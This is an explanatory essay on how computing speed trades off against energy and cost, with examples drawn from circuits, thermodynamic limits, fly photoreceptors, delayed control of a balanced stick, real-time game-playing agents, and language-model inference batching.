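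Their example is a small circuit that adds and compares 8-bit numbers. At 5 volts it handles 40 million items a second, one every 25 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Suppose the designer builds two copies and sends items to them alternately. Each copy now has 50 nanoseconds per item, so it can switch half as fast, and 2.9 volts is enough. Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock rate. According to the course notes of Vesterbacka, in *Low Power Electronics*, the capacitance rises to 2.15 times the original and the voltage falls to 0.58 of it. The power is then

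2.15 × 0.58² × 0.5 = 0.36

of the original. The capacitance more than doubles because the chip needs extra wiring to share out the items and collect the results.

A designer can also use pipelining, which splits one circuit into two stages that work on successive items, like an assembly line. Each stage does half the work in each clock cycle, so it too can run at 2.9 volts. The table compares the designs using figures that Asanovic took from the 1992 paper. The delays follow from the clock rates.

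| Design | Clock | Voltage | Power | Chip area | Delay per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit | 40 MHz | 5.0 | 1 | 1 | 25 ns |
| Two copies | 20 MHz | 2.9 | 0.36 | 3.4 | 50 ns |
| One pipelined circuit | 40 MHz | 2.9 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 50 ns |
| Two pipelined copies | 20 MHz | 2.0 | 0.20 | 3.7 | 100 ns |

All four designs process 40 million items a second. The lowest-power design uses a fifth of the energy per item, but each item takes four times as long to finish.

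Engineers sometimes compare circuits by multiplying energy by delay. The two copies have the lower product, at 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 against 1 for the single fast circuit. Others multiply energy by the square of the delay, which gives speed more weight, and then the single fast circuit comes out lower, at 1 against 1.44. The ranking depends on how much the engineer values speed, just as the ranking of two programs depends on how much weight each second of running time gets.

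One objection to treating these as rival designs is that the owner of the two-copy chip could turn the voltage back up to 5 volts and run both copies at 40 MHz. The chip would then handle twice as many items as the single circuit, with the same delay and only about 8% more energy per item. So the trade-off depends on the cost of chip area. A designer with room for only one copy has to choose between speed and low energy use, while a designer with plenty of room can mostly get either one when needed.

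*A JSSC Classic Paper* (2003), a retrospective in an engineering society's newsletter, reports that other engineers met the idea of freely varying the voltage with "significant skepticism". Using more chip area to reduce power later became common in universities and industry.

### When slower stops being cheaper

Transistors leak a little current even when switched off, so the longer a calculation takes, the more energy it loses to leakage. Lowering the voltage reduces the switching energy but slows the calculation, which increases the leakage energy, so the total is lowest at some intermediate speed.

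Wang and Chandrakasan (2005), in *A 180-mV Subthreshold FFT Processor Using a Minimum Energy Design Methodology*, built a chip to find the speed that uses the least energy. The chip was designed for wireless sensors that run on scavenged power, and it computed Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its component frequencies. It used the least energy, about 155 billionths of a joule per transform, at 0.35 volts and 10,000 clock cycles a second. It still worked at 0.18 volts, but at only 164 cycles a second. Judging from its power at that speed, it used several times as much energy per cycle as at 0.35 volts. Wang and Chandrakasan therefore recommend that a sensor with time to spare finish its work at the lowest-energy speed and then switch off its power supply.

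The lowest-energy speed of a large modern chip is much closer to its top speed. In *GreenLLM*, Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) at clock speeds from 0.21 to 1.41 GHz. Energy use followed a U-shaped curve, and when the chips were reading prompts, it was lowest at 70 to 80% of the top speed. The lowest-energy speed was lower when they were writing replies, because they spent much of that time waiting for data from memory, and a faster clock didn't shorten the wait. In a replay of real chat traffic, running the chips at about 0.75 GHz used about 47% less energy than Nvidia's default setting.

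The last few per cent of speed take a disproportionate amount of energy. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which limiting GPU power cut a large model's energy use by 22 to 24% and its performance by only 5 to 8%.

Owners of these chips still often run them close to top speed, because a slow chip brings in less money. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives prices for Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. An H100 cost about $30,000 in August 2023, while running it at its full 700 watts for five years would cost about $3,000 in electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

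A simple model shows what these prices imply. Let *f* be the clock speed as a fraction of the maximum, and let the electricity bill at full speed be 1 unit. If power grows with the cube of the speed, then over its lifetime the chip does *f* units of work and uses *f*³ units of electricity. With a chip price of *h* units, the cost per unit of work is

(*h* + *f*³)/*f* = *h*/*f* + *f*².

The cost per unit of work is lowest when *f* is the cube root of *h*/2. For the H100, *h* is about 10, which puts the best speed at 1.7 times the chip's maximum, so its owner should run it at full speed. At three-quarters speed, each unit of work would cost about 26% more, because the saving on electricity is small compared with the loss of output from an expensive chip.

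If *h* were 1, the best speed would be about 79% of the maximum. Ho and colleagues say that the cost of powering specialised chips is becoming comparable to the cost of making them (before the seller's markup), so that case is plausible. By this model, a company that gets its chips at cost should run them more slowly than a company that pays the market price, even if the chips and the work are identical. The model leaves out leakage, buildings and cooling, but the cheapest speed still depends partly on prices.

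### The physical floor

Better engineering can make chips more efficient, but there is a limit for any machine that discards information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasure takes a memory that could be in either of two states and puts it in one known state. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states a system might be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

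A machine can reach this minimum only by erasing infinitely slowly. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how much more a fast erasure costs. They modelled a bit as a particle in one of two neighbouring valleys, jostled by the heat around it. To erase the bit, the machine reshapes the valleys so that the particle ends up on the left wherever it began. They proved that the least average work W for an erasure lasting a time τ satisfies

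ln 2 + *v*/(2*D*τ) ≤ W/(*kT*) ≤ ln 2 + 2*v*/(*D*τ).

Here *v* measures how widely the particle's starting position varies, and *D* measures how quickly the particle diffuses. The ratio *v*/*D* is roughly the time the particle takes to wander from one side to the other. If the erasure lasts 100 times *v*/*D*, the extra energy is at most 0.02 *kT*, much less than Landauer's limit of 0.69 *kT*. If it lasts exactly *v*/*D*, the extra energy is between 0.5 and 2 *kT*. If it lasts a hundredth of *v*/*D*, the extra energy is between 50 and 200 *kT*.

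Fast computation produces more heat because of friction. The machine must drag the particle a certain distance, and the drag force grows with speed, so halving the time doubles the heat. Even the best procedure can't avoid friction, but it can shorten the distance. For a very fast erasure, the machine pushes the particle only just over the boundary, which is half as far and produces a quarter of the heat. In three laboratory experiments on slow erasure that Proesmans and colleagues examined, the extra heat was three to six times the theoretical minimum. *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) derives a similar correction for a single quantum particle that interacts strongly with its surroundings.

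Current chips use far more energy than this minimum. Ho and colleagues put the H100 at about 1.4 × 10¹² arithmetic operations on 16-bit numbers per joule, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. That is enough energy to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. Their highest estimate implies that an efficient chip must switch about 48,000 transistors for one such operation. Even if every switch erased a bit, the H100 would be using about 5,000 times the minimum.

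Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to store a bit reliably despite random thermal motion. Charging the wires between transistors probably uses more energy than switching the transistors themselves, and the capacitance per centimetre of wire has barely changed in 15 years. Allowing for both, Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, give or take a factor of about five. So the cost of speed today depends on voltage, leakage and chip prices, not on the kind of friction that Proesmans and colleagues calculated.

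Landauer's limit applies only when a machine erases information. IEEE's guide *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if each output could have come from only one input. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, is not reversible, because three different pairs of inputs give 0. A reversible machine keeps enough information to recover the inputs. Once it has computed the answer, it copies the answer out and runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing information.

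Saving energy this way also requires changing the voltage gradually. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the full supply voltage all at once and loses ½CV² however slowly its clock runs. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time *t*, the current is CV/*t*, and the heat lost in a resistance R is (CV/*t*)² × R × *t*, or C²V²R/*t*. Taking twice as long halves the heat. Hannah Earley, who co-founded Vaire Computing to build such chips, told the science website FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That makes sense if she meant the energy each chip uses per second, since the chip does half as many operations per second and each operation takes half the energy. Two chips at half speed can then do the same work as one at full speed, using half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that AI is the most promising use for such chips because its calculations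 can often be split across many processors.

Evidence from real chips is still modest. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the method is slow and that making up the speed with more chips raises the cost. Reversible computing would lower the minimum energy needed, but it would also tie energy use more closely to speed, since each operation would use less energy the longer it took, until leakage became the larger energy loss.

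*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) measures intelligence by a system's score on a weighted set of tasks, divides the system's power by that score, and derives a minimum for the ratio from Landauer's limit. The derivation assumes that a system's intelligence can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations it performs. This is a strong assumption, since a reversible machine could in principle do the same reasoning with far fewer. The ratio also favors slower systems. A system that takes ten times as long over the same tasks with the same total energy uses a tenth of the power, so its ratio is ten times better even though its answers arrive later.

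### Why more hardware does not always buy speed

Two slow circuits can replace a fast one only if there are two things to do at once. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out how much the rest of a program matters. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared among *n* processors and the rest must run on one, the program runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast. This is now called Amdahl's law. Suppose 95% of the work can be shared. Ten processors make the program 6.9 times as fast, a hundred make it 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand make it 19.6 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% still takes as long as before. With a thousand processors, the average processor is busy about 2% of the time, and the owner pays for the other 98%.

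John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually solve bigger problems. If a thousand processors spend 5% of the running time on work that can't be divided among them and 95% on work that can, one processor would need about 950 times as long to do the same work. He was right that more processors can do more work in the same time, but that doesn't help someone who needs a small problem finished sooner.

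In 1974 Richard Brent, an Australian mathematician, gave a more exact limit based on which steps depend on which others. Call the total number of steps the work, and the number of steps in the longest chain, each needing the result of the one before, the depth. With *p* processors, the time is at most

work/*p* + depth.

We can sort the steps into levels so that each step depends only on steps in earlier levels. The number of levels equals the depth. If *p* processors finish each level before starting the next, a level takes at most (steps in that level)/*p* + 1 units of time, where the extra 1 covers a last round in which some processors are idle. Adding up the levels gives a total time of at most work/*p* + depth. Any schedule takes at least work/*p* and at least the depth, so this one takes at most twice as long as the best possible one.

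Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so one processor needs 1,023 units of time. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten levels. For 32 processors the formula gives at most 42 units, and the actual time is 36. With 512 processors the time falls to 10, and adding more does not reduce it further. Other calculations have a depth almost equal to their work. For example, if each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after division by a large number, no known general shortcut lets extra processors help much. A language model's reply is partly like this, because each token depends on the ones before it.

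A calculation's depth, the number of steps that must run one after another, affects its energy use as well as its time. If a chain of a million steps must finish in a thousandth of a second, each step can take at most a billionth of a second, however many processors there are. At least the chips working on that chain then need a voltage high enough to meet the deadline. With a whole second, each step could take a millionth of a second, and the designer could lower the voltage until leakage used more energy than switching. Adding chips avoids the extra energy needed for speed only when the work splits into independent parts.

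Splitting work between chips also takes energy and time, because the parts must exchange results. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, sending one bit off a chip uses 1 to 10 trillionths of a joule, while an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 0.15 trillionths. Moving one such number to another chip therefore uses as much energy as roughly 100 to 1,000 operations. The distance between chips also adds delay, since light in a vacuum travels only 16 centimetres during one cycle of the H100's clock. Spreading a calculation more widely can therefore make it slower as well as more expensive if its parts often exchange data.

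### Fast and slow cells in the eyes of flies

Nerve cells show a similar trade-off between speed and energy, although they work very differently from transistors. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) compared the same type of light-sensing cell in two species of small fruit fly and two larger, faster fliers, a blowfly and a flesh fly.

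The researchers put a fine electrode into a cell in an intact retina and showed it the same randomly flickering light many times. They took the average response as the signal and the variation around it as the noise, and used these to calculate the cell's information rate in bits per second. They estimated the cell's energy use from its voltage and electrical resistance, using a model of its membrane. Charged particles constantly flow through the membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. For a blowfly cell in bright light, the estimate was close to one that other researchers had obtained by measuring the retina's oxygen use.

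In light close to full daylight, cells from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carried about 200 bits per second, and cells from the two larger flies carried about 1,000. The larger flies' cells used about 25 times as much energy, or about five times as much per bit. When the larger flies' cells were in dimmer light and carried information at the same rate as the fruit fly's, they used about ten times as much energy per bit. Across the four species, total energy use grew roughly with the top information rate to the power of 1.7. Niven and colleagues call this exponent preliminary because it comes from only four species, but energy use clearly grew faster than the information rate.

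Faster cells probably use more energy partly because a membrane that lets more current through responds faster but makes the cell pump back more charged particles. A faster cell also has more of the tiny light-catching projections that reduce noise, and these add to the membrane's area. Both use energy even in the dark, when the cell carries no information. In the dark, the larger flies' cells used about 20 times as much energy as those of *Drosophila melanogaster*.

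Within a single cell, however, the energy used per bit falls as the rate rises. As the light gets brighter, the cell carries more bits, and the energy per bit drops by a factor of about three in the fruit fly and about ten in the larger flies. Part of the reason is that the cell spreads the constant energy it uses to stay ready to respond over more bits. The H100's owner has the same reason to keep the chip busy. A fast cell is therefore most efficient at full speed, and running it slowly doesn't make it as efficient as a slow cell. Neither kind of cell is better at every rate, because a fruit fly's cell can't carry 1,000 bits per second, while a flesh fly's cell uses more energy than a fruit fly's to carry 200.

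*The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* provides similar evidence from deeper in the fly's visual system, comparing one motion-sensitive neuron in blowflies and flesh flies. The blowfly's neuron carried 20% more information but fired about 45% more often, so each pulse carried less information. The study counted pulses and did not measure energy, so it supports the same conclusion only indirectly.

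If spare speed takes a lot of energy even when it isn't used, evolution should favour cells that are only as fast as the animal needs. Niven and colleagues cite crane flies, which fly slowly and have slow light-sensing cells. They also suggest this could help explain why, in the male blowfly's eye, the cells that face forward, towards approaching objects, carry more information per second than the cells that face sideways and backwards.

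## When does a correct answer come too late?

Whether a faster answer is worth the extra energy depends on how much a delay matters. Davis argued that the only drawback of a late answer is the wait. He was responding to Bostrom's claim that a machine as intelligent as a person could become a superintelligence just by getting faster and bigger. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, Davis wrote, then A can do anything B can for a user willing to wait ten times as long.

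He is right about problems that don't change while the machine works on them. A proof found in ten days is as good as the same proof found in one. If both machines run the same program, A's performance profile is B's stretched to ten times its length. B dominates A, but both eventually reach the same quality.

The argument fails when the situation changes during the wait. Suppose both machines start computing the weather for the next 24 hours at midnight. B takes 3 hours and A takes 30. A's forecast arrives six hours after the day has ended, so it is useless even if every detail is correct. Balancing a stick is a cleaner example because we can calculate how much delay is too much.

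### The longest delay that can keep a stick upright

Imagine a uniform stick standing on a hinge at its base. If it leans slightly, gravity makes it lean further, and the acceleration is proportional to the lean:

x″ = *a*·x.

Here x is the lean, x″ is its acceleration, and *a* is 3*g*/(2L), where L is the stick's length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a stick one metre long, *a* is about 14.7 per second squared, so a small lean doubles about every 0.18 seconds.

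A simple controller measures the lean and how fast it is changing, then pushes back with an acceleration of *p* times the lean plus *d* times that speed, where the designer chooses *p* and *d*. Measuring, computing and moving take time, so each push relies on measurements from τ seconds earlier. Stepan (2009), in *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing*, worked out the conditions under which some choice of *p* and *d* can succeed.

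The setting *p* must be larger than *a*, because otherwise gravity is stronger than the push. But if *p* is too large, the late pushes continue after the stick has already swung back, and the swings grow. To find the largest usable *p*, consider the borderline case in which the stick swings steadily, with x = cos(ωt). The acceleration of such a swing is −ω²x, and gravity supplies +*a*x, so the push must equal (*a* + ω²)x at every moment. A push based on old measurements can do this only if

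*p* = (*a* + ω²)·cos(ωτ),

with a matching value of *d*. For slow swings, cos(ωτ) is about 1 − ω²τ²/2, so *p* is about *a* + ω²(1 − *a*τ²/2). This is larger than *a* only if

*a*τ² < 2.

A one-metre stick can be kept up only if the delay is less than about 0.37 seconds. With a longer delay, no setting keeps it up, even with faster swings.

If a language model is the controller and needs to write 20 tokens for each correction, this takes 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second, and the stick falls. At 750 tokens a second, the same text takes 0.03 seconds, and the stick can stay up. The wait for the first token also counts. Jang estimated this wait at half a second for large models, which is already too long.

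*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) rearranges the condition to show that the shortest stick this kind of controller can balance has length ¾*g*τ². That is 7.4 metres for a delay of 1 second and 7.4 centimetres for a delay of 0.1 seconds, so a machine that reacts ten times as fast can balance sticks a hundredth as long. The slower machine fails at any length in between, however long its owner is willing to wait.

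A defender of Davis could reply that the slow machine can do its work in advance. It could spend a week calculating the best *p* and *d*, then pass them to a tiny program that needs only two multiplications and an addition per correction. This extends Davis's argument to anything a designer can foresee. But nobody can measure the stick's current lean in advance, and a surprise the designer didn't plan for still requires a new decision on the spot.

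### Prediction helps, but delay still costs accuracy

Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse. The researchers measured each person's reaction delay by making the stick vanish for half a second and timing the first correction after it reappeared. This delay averaged 0.27 seconds, and the equipment added another 0.12. They then delayed the picture by up to 0.3 seconds more, in steps of 0.05, and at each step looked for the shortest stick the person could balance for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

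The length of the shortest stick a person could balance grew roughly with the square of the delay, and the fit was good for 21 of the 27 people. Everyone needed a longer stick than the theoretical minimum, which Kovacs and colleagues attribute to imprecise sensing and movement. In one of their calculations, a 10% error in how strongly a person responds to the stick's lean more than doubles the shortest length.

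Experts can balance shorter sticks than the formula allows. In *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (2016), Milton, Meyer and colleagues report that seated experts with a delay of 0.23 seconds could balance a real 0.32-metre stick on a fingertip for four minutes. With that delay, the formula gives a minimum length of 0.39 metres, and a model that ignores the weight of the hand gives a much longer one. Milton and colleagues suggest that the experts' brains compensate for the delay by using an internal model to predict where the stick will be. So *a*τ² < 2 limits controllers that react to old measurements, but a controller that predicts can exceed that limit.

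Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove a limit that applies to any controller of a system like this, including ones that predict. Every measurement contains some error, and the controller passes some of it on to the stick. In the worst case, the stick's error is at least e^(√*a*·τ) times the measurement error, because an error in a measurement keeps growing at the stick's own rate until the correction arrives. This result assumes that the person watches a point near the top of the stick. Watching a lower point raises this minimum.

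| Delay (seconds) | Shortest stick without prediction | Least worst-case error growth for a 1 m stick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.7 cm | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 7 cm | 1.5 times |
| 0.23 | 39 cm | 2.4 times |
| 0.4 | 1.2 m | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 7.4 m | 46 times |

With a perfect model and nearly perfect sensors, even a controller with a one-second delay could keep the one-metre stick up. With ordinary sensors, an error magnified 46-fold would soon make it fall. No single deadline therefore applies to every controller, but a later correction is always worse.

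More processing can make balance worse if it adds to the delay. Stepan showed that a simple controller with any delay needs both the angle of lean and how fast it is changing. A brain could work out the speed by comparing successive positions, but that would take extra time. The inner ear instead has separate organs for tilt and rotation, and parts of the visual cortex respond directly to movement.

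### A few bits, delivered promptly

Balancing a stick takes very little information. The controller's uncertainty about the lean grows at the same rate as the lean itself, doubling every 0.18 seconds. Each bit of new information can halve that uncertainty, so the controller needs at least one bit every 0.18 seconds. This rate is √*a*/ln 2, or about 5.5 bits per second for the one-metre stick.

This is an instance of the data-rate theorem, which several groups of control theorists proved around 2000. When a controller corrects a linear system in steps, the minimum number of bits it needs per step is the sum of log₂|λ| over the system's unstable directions, where λ is the factor by which a deviation in that direction grows in one step. At ten steps a second, our stick has one unstable direction with a λ of about 1.47, so the controller needs at least 0.55 bits per step.

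*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that the standard formula assumes a system without random disturbances and an error-free channel. The formula also assumes that the controller's designer knows how the system behaves. When the designer is unsure, the required rate also depends on how large the uncertainty is, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014). The minimum rate only stops the lean from growing without limit, and keeping the lean small requires a higher rate.

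The classical theorem also assumes perfect measurements and gives the minimum number of bits that must reach the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the same minimum applies to the information the sensor itself must supply, even with random disturbances. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns against applying the formula directly to nonlinear systems such as a walking robot, which can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

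A language model that writes 50 tokens a second from a vocabulary of 100,000 could have a throughput of up to about 830 bits per second, 150 times the rate needed to control the stick. It still fails because of its latency, which makes those bits arrive 0.4 seconds late.

Designing a controller is therefore very different from designing a machine for long calculations. Someone searching for a proof wants as many operations as possible for the money. Their machine can run at a slow clock speed, spread the work over many chips, and wait for enough other requests to keep those chips busy. A controller that makes a hundred corrections a second needs only about 300 arithmetic operations a second, but it needs each result within milliseconds. Its hardware must stay free for the next correction, even though this leaves it idle nearly all the time.

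Engineers of such systems also care more about the slowest response than the average one. Suppose a controller takes 0.1 seconds for 999 of every 1,000 corrections and 0.6 seconds for the other one. Its average is still about 0.1 seconds, but about every 100 seconds the stick goes uncorrected for 0.6 seconds, long enough for a small lean to grow tenfold.

### Combining a fast layer with a slow one

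Nerves have the same trade-off between speed and detail. Thick nerve fibres carry signals faster, but fewer of them fit into a nerve of a given size. The human optic nerve has about a million thin fibres, while the nerve from the balance organs has around 20,000 thicker ones. If you shake your head while reading this, the print stays fairly clear, because a reflex driven by the balance organs turns your eyes the opposite way within about a hundredth of a second. If the page shakes instead, the print blurs, because your eyes have to follow it by sight, which takes roughly ten times as long.

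Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, divide the error of such a system into a part caused by delay and a part caused by a limited signalling rate. A small model shows how the two trade off. Suppose random bumps push an object by up to one unit per time step. If corrections arrive T steps late, up to T units of bumps are still uncorrected. If the nerve carries R bits per step, the controller's remaining uncertainty settles at 1/(2^R − 1), because each message divides it by 2^R and each step adds one unit. The total error is

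T + 1/(2^R − 1).

Suppose also that a nerve of a given size can carry R = T/2 bits per step, where T is its delay in steps. Delays of 1, 2 and 4 steps then give total errors of about 3.4, 3.0 and 4.3, so the best single nerve is intermediate in both speed and detail.

A second task is to follow a winding trail that the rider can see well in advance. Delay adds no error to this task as long as it is shorter than the advance view, so only the rate error remains. A slow nerve with a delay of 6 steps carries 3 bits per step and leaves an error of 1/7, or about 0.14. With this nerve for the trail and a nerve with a delay of 2 for the bumps, the total error is about 3.1. A single nerve of twice the size, with a delay of 2 and one bit per step for each task, has a total error of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The two different nerves produce less error than the single nerve with the same amount of tissue.

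Nakahira and colleagues call such a combination a "diversity-enabled sweet spot". They tested the idea with a mountain-biking game in which people steer along a trail using vision while countering bumps by reflex. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) points to a similar arrangement in computers, which combine a small, fast memory with a large, slow one. If 99% of requests take 1 nanosecond because their data is in the fast memory, and the rest take 100 nanoseconds, the average is about 2 nanoseconds. This works only because programs mostly reuse the same data. Similarly, splitting control into layers works when the urgent problems are simple and the complicated ones give some warning.

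Robot makers use the same design. Helix, which the robot company Figure announced in February 2025, runs two neural networks on a humanoid robot. The larger network, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), interprets camera images and spoken instructions 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a summary to the smaller network, which has 80 million parameters and sets the movements of the upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the smaller network on slightly outdated summaries to match the delay on the robot. Helix 02, from January 2026, adds a third network with about 10 million parameters, which handles balance and coordination 1,000 times a second.

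A robot like this does better than either network alone over a wide range of deadlines, which supports the objection that an engineer can combine quick and slow systems. But the combination doesn't make the large network's abilities available at the small network's speed. If a cup starts to slip, the robot can use only what the 80-million-parameter network has learned and instructions that may be a tenth of a second old. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the task the designers could foresee.

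### Programs that learn while the game keeps running

Much research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, uses games that pause while the program chooses its next move. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, studied games that don't pause. They divide the reward a program loses in these games, compared with an ideal player, into three parts.

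- The loss from learning comes from trying things out, and a program in a paused game has it too.
- The loss from inaction comes from moments when the program hasn't chosen an action, so the game continues with some default, such as pressing no button.
- The loss from delay arises because each action responds to an earlier state of the game.

Suppose a network takes half a second to choose an action in a game that runs at 60 frames a second. Working alone, it acts in one frame out of 30. With more hardware, Riemer and colleagues run 30 copies of the network and start them one frame apart, so that a new action is ready for every frame. The number of copies needed is proportional to the time each one takes to choose an action.

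Each action is still half a second old, however, just as the parallel circuits process more items without finishing any single item sooner. The resulting loss depends on how predictable the game is. In the worst case, the loss per action from delay is at least proportional to 1 − *q*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of frames that pass while the network computes. The predictability measure *q* is the probability of the most likely next state in the situation where that probability is lowest. If *q* is 1, delay causes no loss. If *q* is 0.99, 1 − *q*ᵏ is 0.03 for a 3-frame delay and 0.26 for a 30-frame delay.

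Riemer and colleagues tested this on Game Boy and Atari games with networks of 1 million to 1 billion parameters. In *Tetris*, where pieces keep falling, networks with a million parameters or more did no better than random play when they took turns with the game, while the staggered copies did much better. In *Pokémon Blue*, which waits for the player, staggering still let a 100-million-parameter network win more battles in the same time. Results on the Atari games depended on how predictable the game was. The staggered networks beat human scores in *Krull* despite long delays, but they struggled to stay at a human level in *Boxing*, where the opponent moves very randomly.

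These experiments compared two ways of running the same network, so they show that a large network can keep up with a game but not that it plays better than a small one. In early trials, networks of a million parameters with an artificial delay did about as well as the larger ones. The researchers also gave every copy its own processor core and left open how well the method works when the copies must share a chip.

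Limiting computation can help even without a deadline. Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2024), in *Principles of frugal inference and control*, studied controllers that are penalized for every bit of information they keep about the state of the world. When that penalty is small or the penalty for mistakes is large, the best controller makes full use of its measurements. When the penalty on information passes a certain threshold, the controller does better to leave some uncertainty unresolved and make up for it by moving more.

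When the penalty on information is above that level, several controllers tie for the best total score. Some give new measurements little weight and correct gradually, while others give them a lot of weight and keep changing direction. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues slightly changed the mass and arm length of a simulated hovering drone, and some of the tied controllers were far more sensitive to the change than others. A single score would hide this difference, which matters when the drone picks up a load. Their theory approximates the world as linear near the target, and it penalizes the use of information rather than time.

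A program can also learn how often to make decisions. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a standard program for Atari games that makes 12 decisions a second. Their version chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, so it can make as few as 1.5 decisions a second. It loses a little reward for each decision. After the same number of decisions in training, it scored higher than the standard program in 75% of 46 games while averaging 3.6 decisions a second. Its largest shortfall in any game was 30%.

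Part of this gain may come from seeing more of each game, since a program that makes fewer decisions per second plays for longer with the same number of decisions. Orenstein and colleagues doubt this, because the games in which the program saved the most computation were not the ones in which it improved the most. The games paused for each decision, so the experiment measured how much computation the program used but not how much late decisions would hurt its play.

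The program made more decisions when they mattered more. In *Pong* it made more of them just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer after hitting it. In *Breakout* it decided more often as the ball sped up, and less often when the ball was stuck behind the wall of bricks. One program can therefore adapt to many situations, but only under the penalty per decision that it was trained with. When the researchers trained new copies with penalties from a tenth to ten times the original, those trained with higher penalties made fewer decisions. In *Pong* those copies played about as well as the others. In *Breakout* and *Asterix* they scored lower, so the best copy depended on the penalty per decision.

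## Are fast and cheap AI systems different systems?

The researchers who studied Atari games trained a new copy of their program for each penalty, but companies that sell language models can often change the speed without retraining them. In September 2026, OpenAI offered its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at four levels of service. CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending, listed a million output tokens at $25 for the two levels meant for work that can wait, $50 for the standard level and $100 for the fast one. All four levels use the same network. Other fast products use a smaller network or run on unusual chips.

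Buyers care more about speed than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, ten tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, was fast enough a few years ago. Models now reason at length and take many steps to finish a task, so delays add up.

### How a chip produces a token

A language model's weights are arranged in layers. To produce one token, the chip multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the weights of the first layer, passes the results to the second layer, and so on to the last. Each weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, so each token takes about 16 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do up to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic for one token takes at least 0.016 milliseconds.

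Fetching the weights takes far longer. At two bytes each, they fill 16 gigabytes, much more than fits on the processor itself, so the chip keeps them in separate memory next to the processor and reads them again for every token. At 3.3 trillion bytes a second, each reading takes 4.85 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

The remedy is batching. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for many users' tokens before it fetches the next one. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token for each user as

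token latency = the larger of *pN*/*B* and 2*Nb*/*C*.

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* is the number of bytes per weight, *B* is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, *C* is the number of operations it can do per second, and *b* is the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. The formula takes the larger time because the chip can read and calculate simultaneously. Each token uses the latency divided by *b* in chip time. The reading time and the arithmetic time are equal when

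*b* = *pC*/(2*B*).

For 16-bit weights on an H100, this is about 303 requests, whatever the model's size. The table applies the formulas to Llama 3 8B, assuming a chip costs $3 an hour.

| Requests at once | Time per token | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 206 | $4.04 |
| 30 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 6,200 | $0.13 |
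| 303 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 62,500 | $0.013 |
| 1,000 | 16 ms | 62.5 | 62,500 | $0.013 |

Real chips sustain perhaps 70 to 75% of these peak rates, but the pattern is the same. A batch of 303 requests gives both the highest speed per user and the lowest cost per token. Each user gets tokens as quickly as a lone user would, and a larger batch would make everyone wait longer without saving money. A provider with too few customers to fill the batch pays more per token for the same speed, so the cost of an answer depends partly on how many other people are asking questions at the same time.

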